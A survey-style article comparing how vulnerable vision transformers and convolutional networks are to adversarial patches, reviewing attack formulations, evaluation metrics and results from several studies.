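# Adversarial patches against vision transformers and convolutional networks: which is more vulnerable, and why

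## Adversarial patches and the two kinds of network

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses so that a computer-vision model makes a mistake. It can be a square of coloured noise pasted into a digital image, or a printed sticker placed beside a real object. An image containing a patch is one kind of adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model err. The best-known adversarial examples change every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, whereas a patch changes few pixels but usually by a lot.

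Most image recognition uses one of two kinds of neural network. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard choice through the 2010s, apply small filters to neighbouring pixels and combine the results over many layers. Vision transformers, which date from 2020, divide the image into squares and use an operation called attention to share information between every pair of squares. Researchers have compared how easily a patch fools each kind, with conflicting results. Some find transformers more robust, some find them less robust, and some attribute most of the difference to training. The results conflict partly because the studies use different attacks and measure success differently.

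### The attacker's problem

Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its true label. The attacker controls one region of the image, which a mask m marks: m is 1 at every pixel inside the region and 0 elsewhere. If p is the content the attacker puts there, the model receives

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The original pixels survive outside the region and disappear inside it. The attacker's problem is then

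maximise L(f(x′), y) over p, with every value of p between 0 and 1

where the loss L measures how wrong the model's output is, and 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take.

The attacker wants to maximise a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, note that this loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show how to improve the patch. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the true class. They commonly use projected gradient descent, which starts from random pixels, computes how the loss changes with each pixel of the patch, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, resets any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. Lovisotto and colleagues ran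 250 steps per image, while Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, ran 10,000. This attack is untargeted, because any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class beforehand and maximises its probability instead.

### Where the attack came from

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the usual requirement that the change be invisible. They trained one patch over many images, varying its position, size and angle at random, so that it would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, VGG16, a CNN, classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as a banana with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker designed to produce the class "toaster" on the table, the network classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. A few weeks later, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018),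 in *LaVAN*, showed that a patch can be small if it need not work in the physical world. They attacked Inception v3, another CNN, with a 42×42 patch near the corner of a 299×299 image, covering about 2% of the pixels and none of the main object. Patches made for a single image and position produced the chosen wrong class in 91% of trials and some wrong class in 98%, though their pixel values could fall outside the range of a real image. Shifting these patches by one pixel returned the network to its original answer. Patches trained over many images and positions, and restricted to valid pixel values, still produced the chosen class in 74.1% of tests on new images. The networks that Brown and colleagues trained their patches on were also all convolutional, since the vision transformer did not yet exist.

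### How a convolutional network works

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3×3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. In the notation of Gu's thesis *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2022), the output at position (i, j) is

H(i, j) = Σ X(c, i+p−1, j+q−1) · k(c, p, q)

where X is the input, k is the filter, and the sum runs over the colour channels c and the filter's rows p and columns q. The filter's weights are the same at every position, and training fixes them. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map of where in the image its pattern occurs. Between some layers a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value, or the mean, of each small block. After the last layer a classifier turns the remaining features into class probabilities.

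Each output of the first 3×3 convolutional layer depends on a 3×3 square of pixels. An output of the second layer depends on a 3×3 square of first-layer outputs, and therefore on 5×5 pixels, and an output of the third depends on 7×7. The part of the image that can affect a unit is called its receptive field. Pooling makes the field grow faster, because after a 2×2 pooling step each further 3×3 layer widens it by four pixels instead of two. A patch in one corner can therefore affect only nearby units in the early layers, but it can affect more distant ones in later layers.

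Early CNNs were shallow. LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits, had two convolutional layers, and AlexNet had five. Adding more layers failed at first because the training signal faded to almost nothing on its way back to the early layers. ResNet solved this with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. This made networks of more than 100 layers trainable. Comparisons with transformers usually use the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, to represent CNNs.

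### How a vision transformer works

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, by applying an architecture for text to images with as few changes as possible. The model splits an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² squares of P×P pixels. For P = 16 and three colour channels, each square holds 768 numbers. A learned matrix maps these numbers to a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the square's position. The result is a token, the transformer's unit of input. One more token, the class token, corresponds to no square and starts out the same for every image. All the tokens pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in the Base model and 32 in the largest, and a classifier makes its prediction from the class token's final state alone.

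Each layer has two parts. The second is a small ordinary network that processes every token separately. The first is self-attention, in which tokens exchange information, and its formula goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. Q, K and V hold these vectors, one row per token. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, including its own, to get one score per token. It divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, because large scores make the softmax's gradients almost vanish. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1. The token's new content is the sum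 of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel with different matrices (12 in the Base model) and joins their outputs.

The exponential makes the weights very sensitive to differences in score. When 197 tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one token's score exceeds the others by 5, its weight rises to about 43%.

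Self-attention differs from convolution in two ways that matter for patches. Vaswani and colleagues note that one self-attention layer connects every position with every other, whereas a convolutional network needs a stack of layers to connect distant positions, and the stack must grow with the distance. A transformer also computes its attention weights from each image, while a trained convolutional filter has the same weights for every image. An attacker who controls some pixels therefore has some control over the attention weights.

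Cutting the image into squares reduces the computation that attention requires. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so attention between all pairs of pixels would need about 2.5 billion weights per head and layer. Squares of 16×16 pixels give a 14×14 grid of 196 tokens, and even with the class token added, the number of weights falls below 40,000.

A 16×16 patch that lines up with the token grid fills exactly one token. In a 224×224 image, which has 196 tokens, that is 0.51% of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the token size the same for larger images, so a 384×384 image has 576 tokens (24×24), and the same patch covers 0.17% of it. A 32×32 patch on the grid fills four tokens and covers 2.04% of a 224×224 image, close to the 2% that Karmon and colleagues used. If a 16×16 patch doesn't line up with the grid, it can overlap as many as four tokens and fill none.

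DeiT has the same architecture as ViT, but its developers trained it with heavy data augmentation on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. The original ViT needed 14 million to 300 million images to overtake the best CNNs.

### Settings that comparisons mix

Researchers use the term "patch attack" for experiments that differ in at least five ways, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

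A patch may be per-image, optimised for one photograph, or universal, meant to work on many. Universal patches are much harder to make small. According to Karmon and colleagues, the patches of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of conditions. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* leaves universal attacks out of its comparison because they achieve very little with a patch the size of one token. The benchmark *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) does use universal patches, which are optimised on an ensemble of models and then applied unchanged to others. A low success rate on such a benchmark may reflect poor transfer between models as much as the robustness of the model under test.

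The patch's position also matters. Lovisotto and colleagues fix the patch in the top-left corner, and note that a patch in the centre could have a larger effect on a CNN. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let the attacker choose the position. Against a transformer, the attacker picks the token that draws the most attention in a middle layer. Against a CNN, the attacker uses a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the image affects the output. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) make the strictest assumptions in *PatchCleanser*, a paper on defences, where the attacker can put the patch anywhere on the image and knows every detail of the defence.

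*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a patch as a localised region whose colours can change with little or no limit, and most studies let its pixels take any valid image value. Some add a bounded test, in which each pixel must stay close to its original value. Fu and colleagues also vary how many pixels inside the attacked token may change.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the model repeatedly or build the patch on a substitute model, in which case it may not transfer. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on attacks against traffic signs, uses a third label, grey-box, for perturbations made on a known model and transferred to others. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, still sorts attacks on vision into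 white-box and black-box, and divides each group into digital and physical attacks.

A digital attack writes the patch directly into the image file. *The Outline of Deception* divides a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing the scene with a camera, and carrying out the attack. The pattern must still work after printing alters its colours, and under different angles and lighting. Brown and colleagues advised readers who wanted to try their printed sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

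| Work | Patch made for | Position | Pixel values | Knowledge | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | many images | random | any valid value; also a disguised version | white-box and black-box | digital and printed |
| Karmon and colleagues | one image, or many | near a corner, or random | valid range, or beyond it | white-box | digital |
| Gu and colleagues | one image | set beforehand, on the token grid | any valid value; one bounded test | white-box | digital |
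| Fu and colleagues | one image | attacker picks the token | no limit; sparse and bounded variants | white-box | digital |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | one image | top-left corner | any valid value | white-box | digital |

Only the last three compare transformers with CNNs, all in the per-image, white-box, digital setting. This setting is the easiest for an attacker and the least like a physical attack such as a sticker on a road sign.

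### Counting success

Fu et al. and Lovisotto et al. report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. Gu et al. report the fooling rate, which is the share of images classified correctly by both models without an attack that a given model gets wrong once the patch is in place. Some other researchers compute each model's fooling rate over all the images that model classifies correctly without an attack.

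A fooling rate computed only over the images a model classified correctly before the attack can rank two models differently from robust accuracy. Suppose model A classifies 90 of 100 images correctly without the attack and 60 under it, while model B classifies 70 and 50 correctly. A has the higher robust accuracy, 60% to 50%. But the attack fooled A on 30 of its 90 correctly classified images, a fooling rate of 33%, and B on 20 of its 70, or 29%, so B ranks higher by fooling rate. The rankings differ because A was more accurate before the attack.

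Robust accuracy and fooling rate can also rank the two kinds of network differently in published results. Lovisotto and colleagues tried a black-box attack based on random search, which lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 70.8% and that of a large DeiT with 384×384 input from 82.0% to 71.2%. DeiT has the higher robust accuracy, but if the attack corrected no wrong answers, ResNet-50 has the lower fooling rate, at 12.2% against 13.2%. Neither gap should count for much, because the difference in robust accuracy is four images out of 1,000 and the patch covered a smaller share of DeiT's larger input.

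Counting only images that both models classify correctly prevents robust accuracy and fooling rate from conflicting, because on those images robust accuracy is 100% minus the fooling rate. This excludes images that only one model classifies correctly. Gu and colleagues reduce the number excluded by training each ResNet with the same recipe as its DeiT counterpart, which gives the two similar accuracy on clean images.

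Both measures depend on how good the attack is. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, the Base ViT kept 49.8% accuracy against random search but only 13.5% against plain gradient steps with a patch of the same size. A high robust accuracy may therefore mean either a sturdy model or a weak attack.

Certified accuracy avoids this problem. It is the share of test images that a defended model provably classifies correctly, whatever a patch of a stated size contains. Xiang and colleagues certify 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere in the image, with 83.9% accuracy when there is no patch. A model's accuracy against the strongest possible patch of that size therefore lies between its certified accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has yet produced.

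## The case that transformers are more robust

A transformer's attention weights depend on the image, while a CNN's filter weights are fixed after training. A CNN therefore applies the same weights to a damaged region as to any other, whereas a transformer can give that region little weight and draw on intact regions anywhere in the image. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) call this a dynamic receptive field, because the part of the image that shapes the prediction changes with the image's content. They credit it for the transformer's tolerance of missing regions, and also report that transformers resist adversarial patches better than CNNs.

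### Blacking out parts of the image

Naseer and colleagues divided each 224×224 image into the usual 196 squares, set the pixels of some squares to zero, and measured accuracy on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The black squares in this test, called PatchDrop, are not adversarial patches, because nobody optimised their content. In the main version, they picked the squares at random and averaged five runs. With half of each image black, DeiT-small still reached 70% accuracy, while ResNet-50, which has about as many parameters, fell to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. With 80% black, a DeiT could still reach about 60%, and with 90% black, DeiT-base reached 37%.

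The choice of which squares to black out made only a moderate difference. In two further versions, Naseer and colleagues used a separate transformer to locate the main object, then removed either object or background squares. The Base DeiT, which scores 81.7% on intact images, stayed near 70% in both. They also shifted the black squares off the token grid, in case alignment with the tokens favoured transformers. The ranking mostly held, although the accuracy of the large ViT dropped significantly. With much bigger squares, 56 pixels wide, the gap between transformers and convolutional networks narrowed considerably once the squares hid most of the image.

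The Base DeiT's attention maps, averaged over the whole validation set with the same squares black in every image, show that its early layers attended to all areas and its later layers mostly to the intact squares. As a result, the final features changed little. With half the image black, the correlation between the class tokens for the damaged and original images was 0.77, compared with 0.13 for the equivalent features of ResNet-50.

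Another of their experiments complicates the comparison. They shrank each image to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 frame. DeiT-small classified 62.9% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. The whole object was still visible, so missing information cannot explain most of the ResNet's failure. The black area must have disturbed the network, perhaps because ResNet-50 averages its final features over all positions or because its training images contained nothing similar. The 0.1% in the main test therefore probably overstates how much a CNN depends on seeing the entire object. DeiT was also trained with heavy augmentation that the plain ResNet-50 lacked.

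### The test with universal patches

Naseer and colleagues then attacked the networks with real adversarial patches. The patches were universal and untargeted, in the style of Brown and colleagues, with no limit on the pixel values. Over five runs on the validation set, transformers kept higher average accuracy than the CNN, including transformers with fewer parameters. DeiT models trained on stylised images, which push a network to rely on shape instead of texture, were much more vulnerable than the same models trained on ordinary ImageNet.

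This is the most direct evidence in the early literature that transformers are more robust, but universal attacks are weak because the pattern isn't tailored to the tokens of a particular image. One model can be more robust than another to these attacks and still fail against a patch made for one photograph.

### Changes to the whole image, and the role of pre-training data

Supporters of this view draw on evidence like that in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021), which did not test patches but compared ViTs with ResNets of similar capacity under changes to the entire image. Each model was pretrained on standard ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or Google's JFT-300M (300 million). The study measured accuracy on clean images and on ImageNet-C, which contains images degraded by noise, blur,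 weather effects and compression. It also ran a white-box attack with eight steps of projected gradient descent, in which each pixel could change by at most one grey level.

The table compares one pair of models, a large ViT with 307 million parameters and a ResNet with 401 million. The results under attack come from 1,000 images.

| Pre-training data | Clean: ViT-L/16 | Clean: ResNet-101x3 | ImageNet-C: ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-C: ResNet-101x3 | Under attack: ViT-L/16 | Under attack: ResNet-101x3 |
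|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5% | 80.3% | 49.3% | 53.4% | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | 85.1% | 84.5% | 70.0% | 63.1% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| JFT-300M | 87.1% | 86.3% | 76.1% | 69.2% | 19.7% | 19.5% |

On degraded images, the ViT was about four points less accurate than the ResNet when trained on standard ImageNet. With either larger dataset it was about seven points more accurate, even though the two models were then almost equally accurate on clean images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that ViTs with enough pre-training are at least as robust as comparable ResNets to a broad range of perturbations.

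Under attack, by contrast, the ViT's advantage shrank as the training data grew. The same happened across the four pairs that Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked: the ViT kept more accuracy in all four when trained on standard ImageNet, in three with ImageNet-21k, and in only one with JFT-300M. Some of the gaps amount to a few images, and they describe the two kinds of network as equally vulnerable to this attack. So even in a study that favours transformers, the models that coped best with natural degradation had no clear advantage against an adversary.

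### Natural corruption on matched pairs

Gu and colleagues used identical training recipes, which reduces the problem of unequal training. They paired DeiT-small with ResNet-50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet-18, and left out distillation, an optional step in which DeiT learns from another network's outputs. DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and 79.9% clean accuracy, against 25 million and 78.8% for ResNet-50. DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 are less closely matched, with 5 million parameters and 72.2% for DeiT-tiny against 12 million and 69.4% for ResNet-18.

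For each of 10,000 images that both networks classified correctly, they corrupted some of the 196 token-sized squares, chosen at random. They used 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at its highest severity, and gave both networks the same corrupted images. The table shows the fooling rates, averaged over all 15 types.

| Corrupted squares, of 196 | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
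|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 96 | 7.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| 160 | 22.1% | 43.4% | 35.8% | 56.4% |
| 196 | 38.9% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 61.3% |

With four squares corrupted, neither kind of network lost much accuracy. With 96 corrupted, ResNet-50 made about two and a half times as many errors as DeiT-small, but with all 196 corrupted it made only about 1.3 times as many. This is roughly what one would expect if transformers gain by shifting attention to clean tokens. No clean tokens are left when every square is corrupted, so the small remaining advantage must have another source.

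These gaps are far smaller than the one between 70% and 0.1% in the PatchDrop test, which also damaged about half the image. The two results aren't directly comparable, because blurred or noisy squares, unlike black ones, still carry some information. Still, ResNet-50 classified more than four-fifths of these images correctly with 96 squares corrupted, so damaging half the image doesn't always ruin a CNN's accuracy.

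Gu and colleagues also examined where the networks attended. For DeiT they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each square contributes to the prediction. When corrupted squares covered the main object, DeiT attended to them less. When they lay in the background, they drew a little attention, but most of it stayed on the object. Rollout does not work on ResNet, so they averaged its final feature maps instead, and these looked almost the same with and without corruption. The pictures fit the explanation, but they are only examples, and the method differed between the networks. They also don't measure how much of the difference in errors attention accounts for.

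### From random damage to a patch

Drawing a conclusion about patches from these results requires several premises. One is that attention weights depend on the content of the image, which is true by construction. Another is that trained transformers shift weight away from damaged regions, which the attention maps in both studies support.

The argument also requires that this shift in weight is what keeps accuracy high, and the evidence for that is mixed. Naseer and colleagues ran PatchDrop on Swin, a transformer whose tokens exchange information only within local windows, and found that Swin also clearly beat ResNet-50. Bhojanapalli and colleagues blocked attention between distant tokens in trained ViTs, while still letting the class token attend to everything, and accuracy declined only gradually. These results don't count against content-dependent weights, but they suggest that long-range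 attention between image tokens matters less than the usual account implies.

A patch that fills one token covers only 0.5% of the image, far less than the 50% that DeiT-small tolerated losing.

The last premise is that a patch affects attention in the same way as random damage, so that the model gives it little weight. This is the weak point. Random corruption has no connection to the model's weights, whereas an attacker with white-box access chooses the content of the patch by using them. In the notation of the previous section, the two tests measure different quantities:

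random damage: the average of L(f(x′), y) over contents p drawn at random

attack: the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all permitted contents p

Low average damage does not usefully limit the worst-case damage. Gu and colleagues measured damage from 15 types of corruption, while an attacker can search over all 768 pixel values in a single token. Because the attention weights depend on those pixels, the attacker can find content that raises the weight of the damaged token. The mechanism that lets a transformer discount a blurred square can therefore also make it attend to an adversarial patch. On the same matched pairs, Gu and colleagues found that optimised patches reversed the ranking.

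The distinction also applies beyond patches. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, describes vision transformers as resilient to natural variation but vulnerable to attacks that alter an image's frequency components, even imperceptibly. It also notes that early claims of robustness were often based on comparisons of large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs.

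### Recent results in favour of transformers

The view still has supporters. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) attributes transformers' greater robustness to attack to self-attention, but adds that the advantage shrinks when CNNs are trained similarly. The finding about missing regions has also held up on newer models. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with text. Transformer and convolutional versions were about equally accurate on fully visible vehicles, but the transformers did substantially better when scattered occlusion hid parts of the vehicles. The training method also affected the results.

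The largest recent gap in favour of transformers under adversarial patches comes from Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*. They pasted the ten patches of the ImageNet-Patch benchmark onto 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes and tested ten classifiers. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 fell from 85.1% to 82.7%, and that of a small Swin from 85.7% to 83.7%. ResNet-50 fell from 82.7% to 60.9%, and VGG-16 from 78.3% to 46.5%. When they also added noise made of random extreme pixel values, accuracy fell to 62.8% for ViT-B/16 and 12.5% for ResNet-50. They interpret this as a general weakness of convolutional models and comparatively stronger robustness in models with global attention.

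The setting favours transformers, however. Kumar and Agarwal note that the benchmark's makers optimised the patches on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, all of them CNNs. This is a transfer attack for both ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, but the patches were made on models from ResNet-50's own family. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found that perturbations made on a ResNet with gradient descent lowered a ViT's accuracy by at most 1.3 points, although their perturbations were faint and covered the whole image. The new result is good evidence that a patch made for CNNs does little harm to a transformer, but it doesn't show how either model would fare against a patch made for it.

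Object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, provide a test without this problem. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) introduces PatchBandit, a black-box attack that builds its patch using the target detector's scores. It achieved "strict suppression", meaning that it hid an object from the detector, at a rate of 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer, compared with 77.5% against YOLOv5 and 89.7% against Faster R-CNN, which are both convolutional. The two convolutional detectors differ by 12 points, so other design features matter too, and the 18-point gap between YOLOS and YOLOv5 can't all be due to attention.

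Transformers also differ widely in robustness. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attacked four ViT-B/16 models with the same basic architecture but different pre-training, after adapting each to tell images of people from other images. The patches were large, 30% to 60% of the image size, and had to work at random positions. The share of people missed ranged from 40% for one model to 99.97% for another.

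## The case that transformers are more vulnerable

People who consider transformers more vulnerable expect a transformer to fail before a CNN of similar size and accuracy when an attacker optimises the content of a whole token. This view is compatible with every result on random damage.

The argument is that an attacker who can set every pixel in a token has wide control over the vector the transformer computes from it. In DeiT-small, a token's 768 pixel values become a vector of 384 numbers, and the attacker is limited mainly by the range of valid pixel values. The token's key and value are both computed from this vector, and the first attention layer can pass the value to every other token. In a CNN, the patch's influence spreads by only a few pixels per layer at first. Gu and colleagues argue that attention explains both the transformer's weakness against patches and its resistance to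 random damage.

### Two networks with the same training

Gu and colleagues ran their adversarial test on the same pairs they had used for natural corruption. They used 10,000 steps of gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size of 2/255 of the pixel range and no limit on how far a pixel could change. Patch-Fool and the Attention-Fool attack of Lovisotto and colleagues add a loss term that rewards drawing attention to the patch. Gu and colleagues used no such term, so their loss was not tailored to transformers.

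The table gives fooling rates, averaged over 19,600 images.

| Patched tokens | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

One optimised token fooled DeiT-small about twice as often as ResNet-50. It also harmed DeiT-small far more than severe random corruption of 32 squares did.

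Patching a second token helps the attacker more than it would if each token had a separate, equal chance of fooling the network. In that case, two-token attacks would fail on about 15% of images for DeiT-small and about 48% for ResNet-50, but they actually failed on 4.6% and 40.7%. Tokens optimised together seem to reinforce each other, especially in the transformer. Four tokens, about 2% of the image, also fool ResNet-50 on most images, so its advantage is limited to very small patches.

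The targeted attack gave the same ranking. Gu and colleagues picked a random wrong class for each image and optimised one token to make the model predict it. The attack succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet-50, and on 32.3% for DeiT-tiny and 15.4% for ResNet-18. The relative gaps are wider than in the untargeted test.

Successful attacks took a mean of 294 steps on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet-50, and 65 on DeiT-tiny and 342 on ResNet-18. These means probably understate the difference, because each covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. The attack succeeded on twice as many images for DeiT-small as for ResNet-50, so DeiT-small's mean includes harder images. The CNNs probably didn't resist the attack only because it stopped too early, since the limit of 10,000 steps was more than 20 times either CNN's mean. The attack could still have failed because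 gradient ascent got stuck, which extra steps don't always fix.

### What the matched design leaves open

The two networks in each pair had similar accuracy and identical training, so differences in data or augmentation can't explain the 31-point gap. Gu and colleagues also tested a patch that doesn't line up with the token grid and a change too faint to see. The transformers remained more vulnerable in both cases.

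Their test of MLP-Mixer supports the claim that attention is responsible. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into tokens, but it combines them with weights that are fixed after training. One patched token fooled the Base version on 31.4% of images, close to the figure for ResNet-50, so dividing an image into tokens is not enough to cause the weakness. Attention alone isn't enough either, because Swin, which uses windowed attention, was about as robust as the CNNs. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that the weakness comes from attention across the whole image.

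Identical training doesn't remove every other difference between the networks. The recipe was developed for DeiT, and the ResNets might have been more or less robust with one of their own. The networks also differ in their normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network on a stable scale. Gu and colleagues show that such details can matter a great deal. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with techniques that some other CNNs use. One patch fooled the network on 51.3% of images when it used weight standardisation and on 71.1% when it also used group normalisation, although clean accuracy was almost the same. They conclude that a gap in robustness can't be blindly attributed to architecture.

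The sample may also be less varied than its size suggests. Gu and colleagues report a fooling rate for each of the 196 patch positions, and 19,600 is 100 times 196, so they may have tested only 100 different photographs, each at every position. The 31-point gap would probably remain with a more varied sample, but smaller differences might not.

All four networks are also small and were trained only on standard ImageNet. The test doesn't cover transformers with large-scale pre-training, the group that did best on natural corruption.

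### Letting the attacker choose the tokens

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, gave the attacker a choice of position. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss at every pixel of the unaltered image and gives each 16×16 square b a score:

S(b) = √( Σ (∂L/∂xᵢ)² )

The sum runs over the pixels xᵢ in the square. A high score means that small changes to the square would change the loss a lot. The attacker takes the K squares with the highest scores and changes their pixels by gradient ascent, stopping when the model makes a mistake or after 100 steps. The attack on the CNNs was the same and used the same grid of squares.

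Joshi and colleagues tested publicly available models on the same 300 ImageNet images, and the table gives accuracy on those images. The models' developers had trained them in different ways.

| Model | Kind | No attack | 1 token | 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | transformer | 88.7% | 13.6% | 0.9% |
| DeiT | transformer | 85.7% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| DeiT, distilled | transformer | 87.7% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
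| ResNet-50 | CNN | 85.4% | 19.9% | 4.7% |
| Wide ResNet | CNN | 87.0% | 26.6% | 10.0% |
| MLP-Mixer | neither | 83.7% | 26.9% | 5.3% |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 85.7% | 49.5% | 32.2% |

The paper summarises its one-token result by saying that ResNets keep up to about 30 points more accuracy than transformers. That gap comes from ResNet-101 alone. On the 300 test images, ResNet-50 beat the distilled DeiT by two points, or about six images, and ViT-224 by six points, or about nineteen. Each of these percentages has a standard error of roughly two points, so ResNet-50's lead over DeiT could easily be chance. MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolution nor attention, did better than ResNet-50.

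Joshi and colleagues searched for good attack settings for each model, and ResNet-101 was the only one that ended up with a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.1. In some of their results they label it ResNet-101d, the name of a later variant with redesigned early layers. Its high score may therefore reflect its particular design or training as much as convolution. A limit of 100 steps could also favour CNNs, because successful attacks on them took longer in Gu and colleagues' test, but the two attacks update pixels differently, so their step counts aren't directly comparable.

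The result with two tokens is firmer. Every transformer in the table fell to 1% accuracy or below, while the CNNs kept between 4.7% and 32.2%. With five tokens, the transformers fell to zero and ResNet-101 kept 8.6%, though ResNet-50's 0.3% amounts to a single image. A ViT with 384×384 input did worst in the one-token test, at 1.3%, but the attacker was allowed three tokens on that model to compensate for the larger image.

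In the test by Joshi and colleagues, a one-token patch fooled ResNet-50 on 77% of the images it had classified correctly, against 31% in the test by Gu and colleagues. For DeiT the figures are 80% and 62%. Patch position probably explains some of the difference between the studies. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre of the image fool a ResNet much more often than patches in the corners, while position makes little difference to DeiT, so an attacker who can choose the position gains more against the ResNet. The models in the two studies were also trained differently, so the effects of position and training can't be separated. Either way, the matched test by Gu and colleagues may overstate how much safer a ResNet-50 is when the attacker is free to place the patch.

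### Results on later models

In 2023 the same group, Joshi, Akula and colleagues, repeated the experiment with newer models and 10,000 images. In *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, they conclude that plain transformers are much more sensitive than the best current CNNs. Their one-token results are more mixed. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Kind | No attack | 1 token |
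|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | transformer, windowed attention | 85.1% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | CNN | 86.7% | 64.5% |
| ViT-224 | transformer | 85.0% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-101-D | CNN | 82.1% | 54.5% |
| BEiT-Base | transformer | 84.7% | 54.5% |
| DeiT, distilled | transformer | 83.2% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 80.1% | 38.3% |
| Wide ResNet | CNN | 78.3% | 34.6% |
| DeiT III Small | transformer | 81.5% | 21.3% |

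ViT-224 was the weakest model in the 2021 table and now ranks above all three ResNets. Its accuracy under attack rose from 13.6% to 59.5%, far more than sampling error on 300 images could produce. Different pre-trained weights under the same model name or different attack settings could explain the rise. ConvNeXt V2, a CNN from 2023, did better than the plain transformers in the newer table but worse than Swin. The two families overlap so much that whether a model is a transformer is a poor predictor of how well it will withstand one patched token.

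Joshi and colleagues report that CNNs generally outperformed plain transformers at larger token budgets, and that transformer accuracy dropped sharply with as few as four patched tokens. They also found that CLIP models with transformer image encoders were vulnerable even to one. Both studies by this group and the matched test therefore support the claim that plain transformers lose accuracy faster as more tokens are patched. The claim that they are more vulnerable to a single patched token is much less secure.

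Transformers vary widely in other tests as well. Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, ran Patch-Fool on 2,500 ImageNet images, attacking randomly chosen tokens. With one token attacked, a small ViT kept 0.1% accuracy and a Base ViT 12.2%. The tiny, small and Base versions of DeiT kept 4.9%, 6.6% and 25.4%, while three sizes of Swin kept between 40.3% and 52.6%. DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, the two transformers in the matched pairs, are thus among the weaker transformers tested. The patch test included no CNN, so it can't show whether the larger transformers would have matched one.

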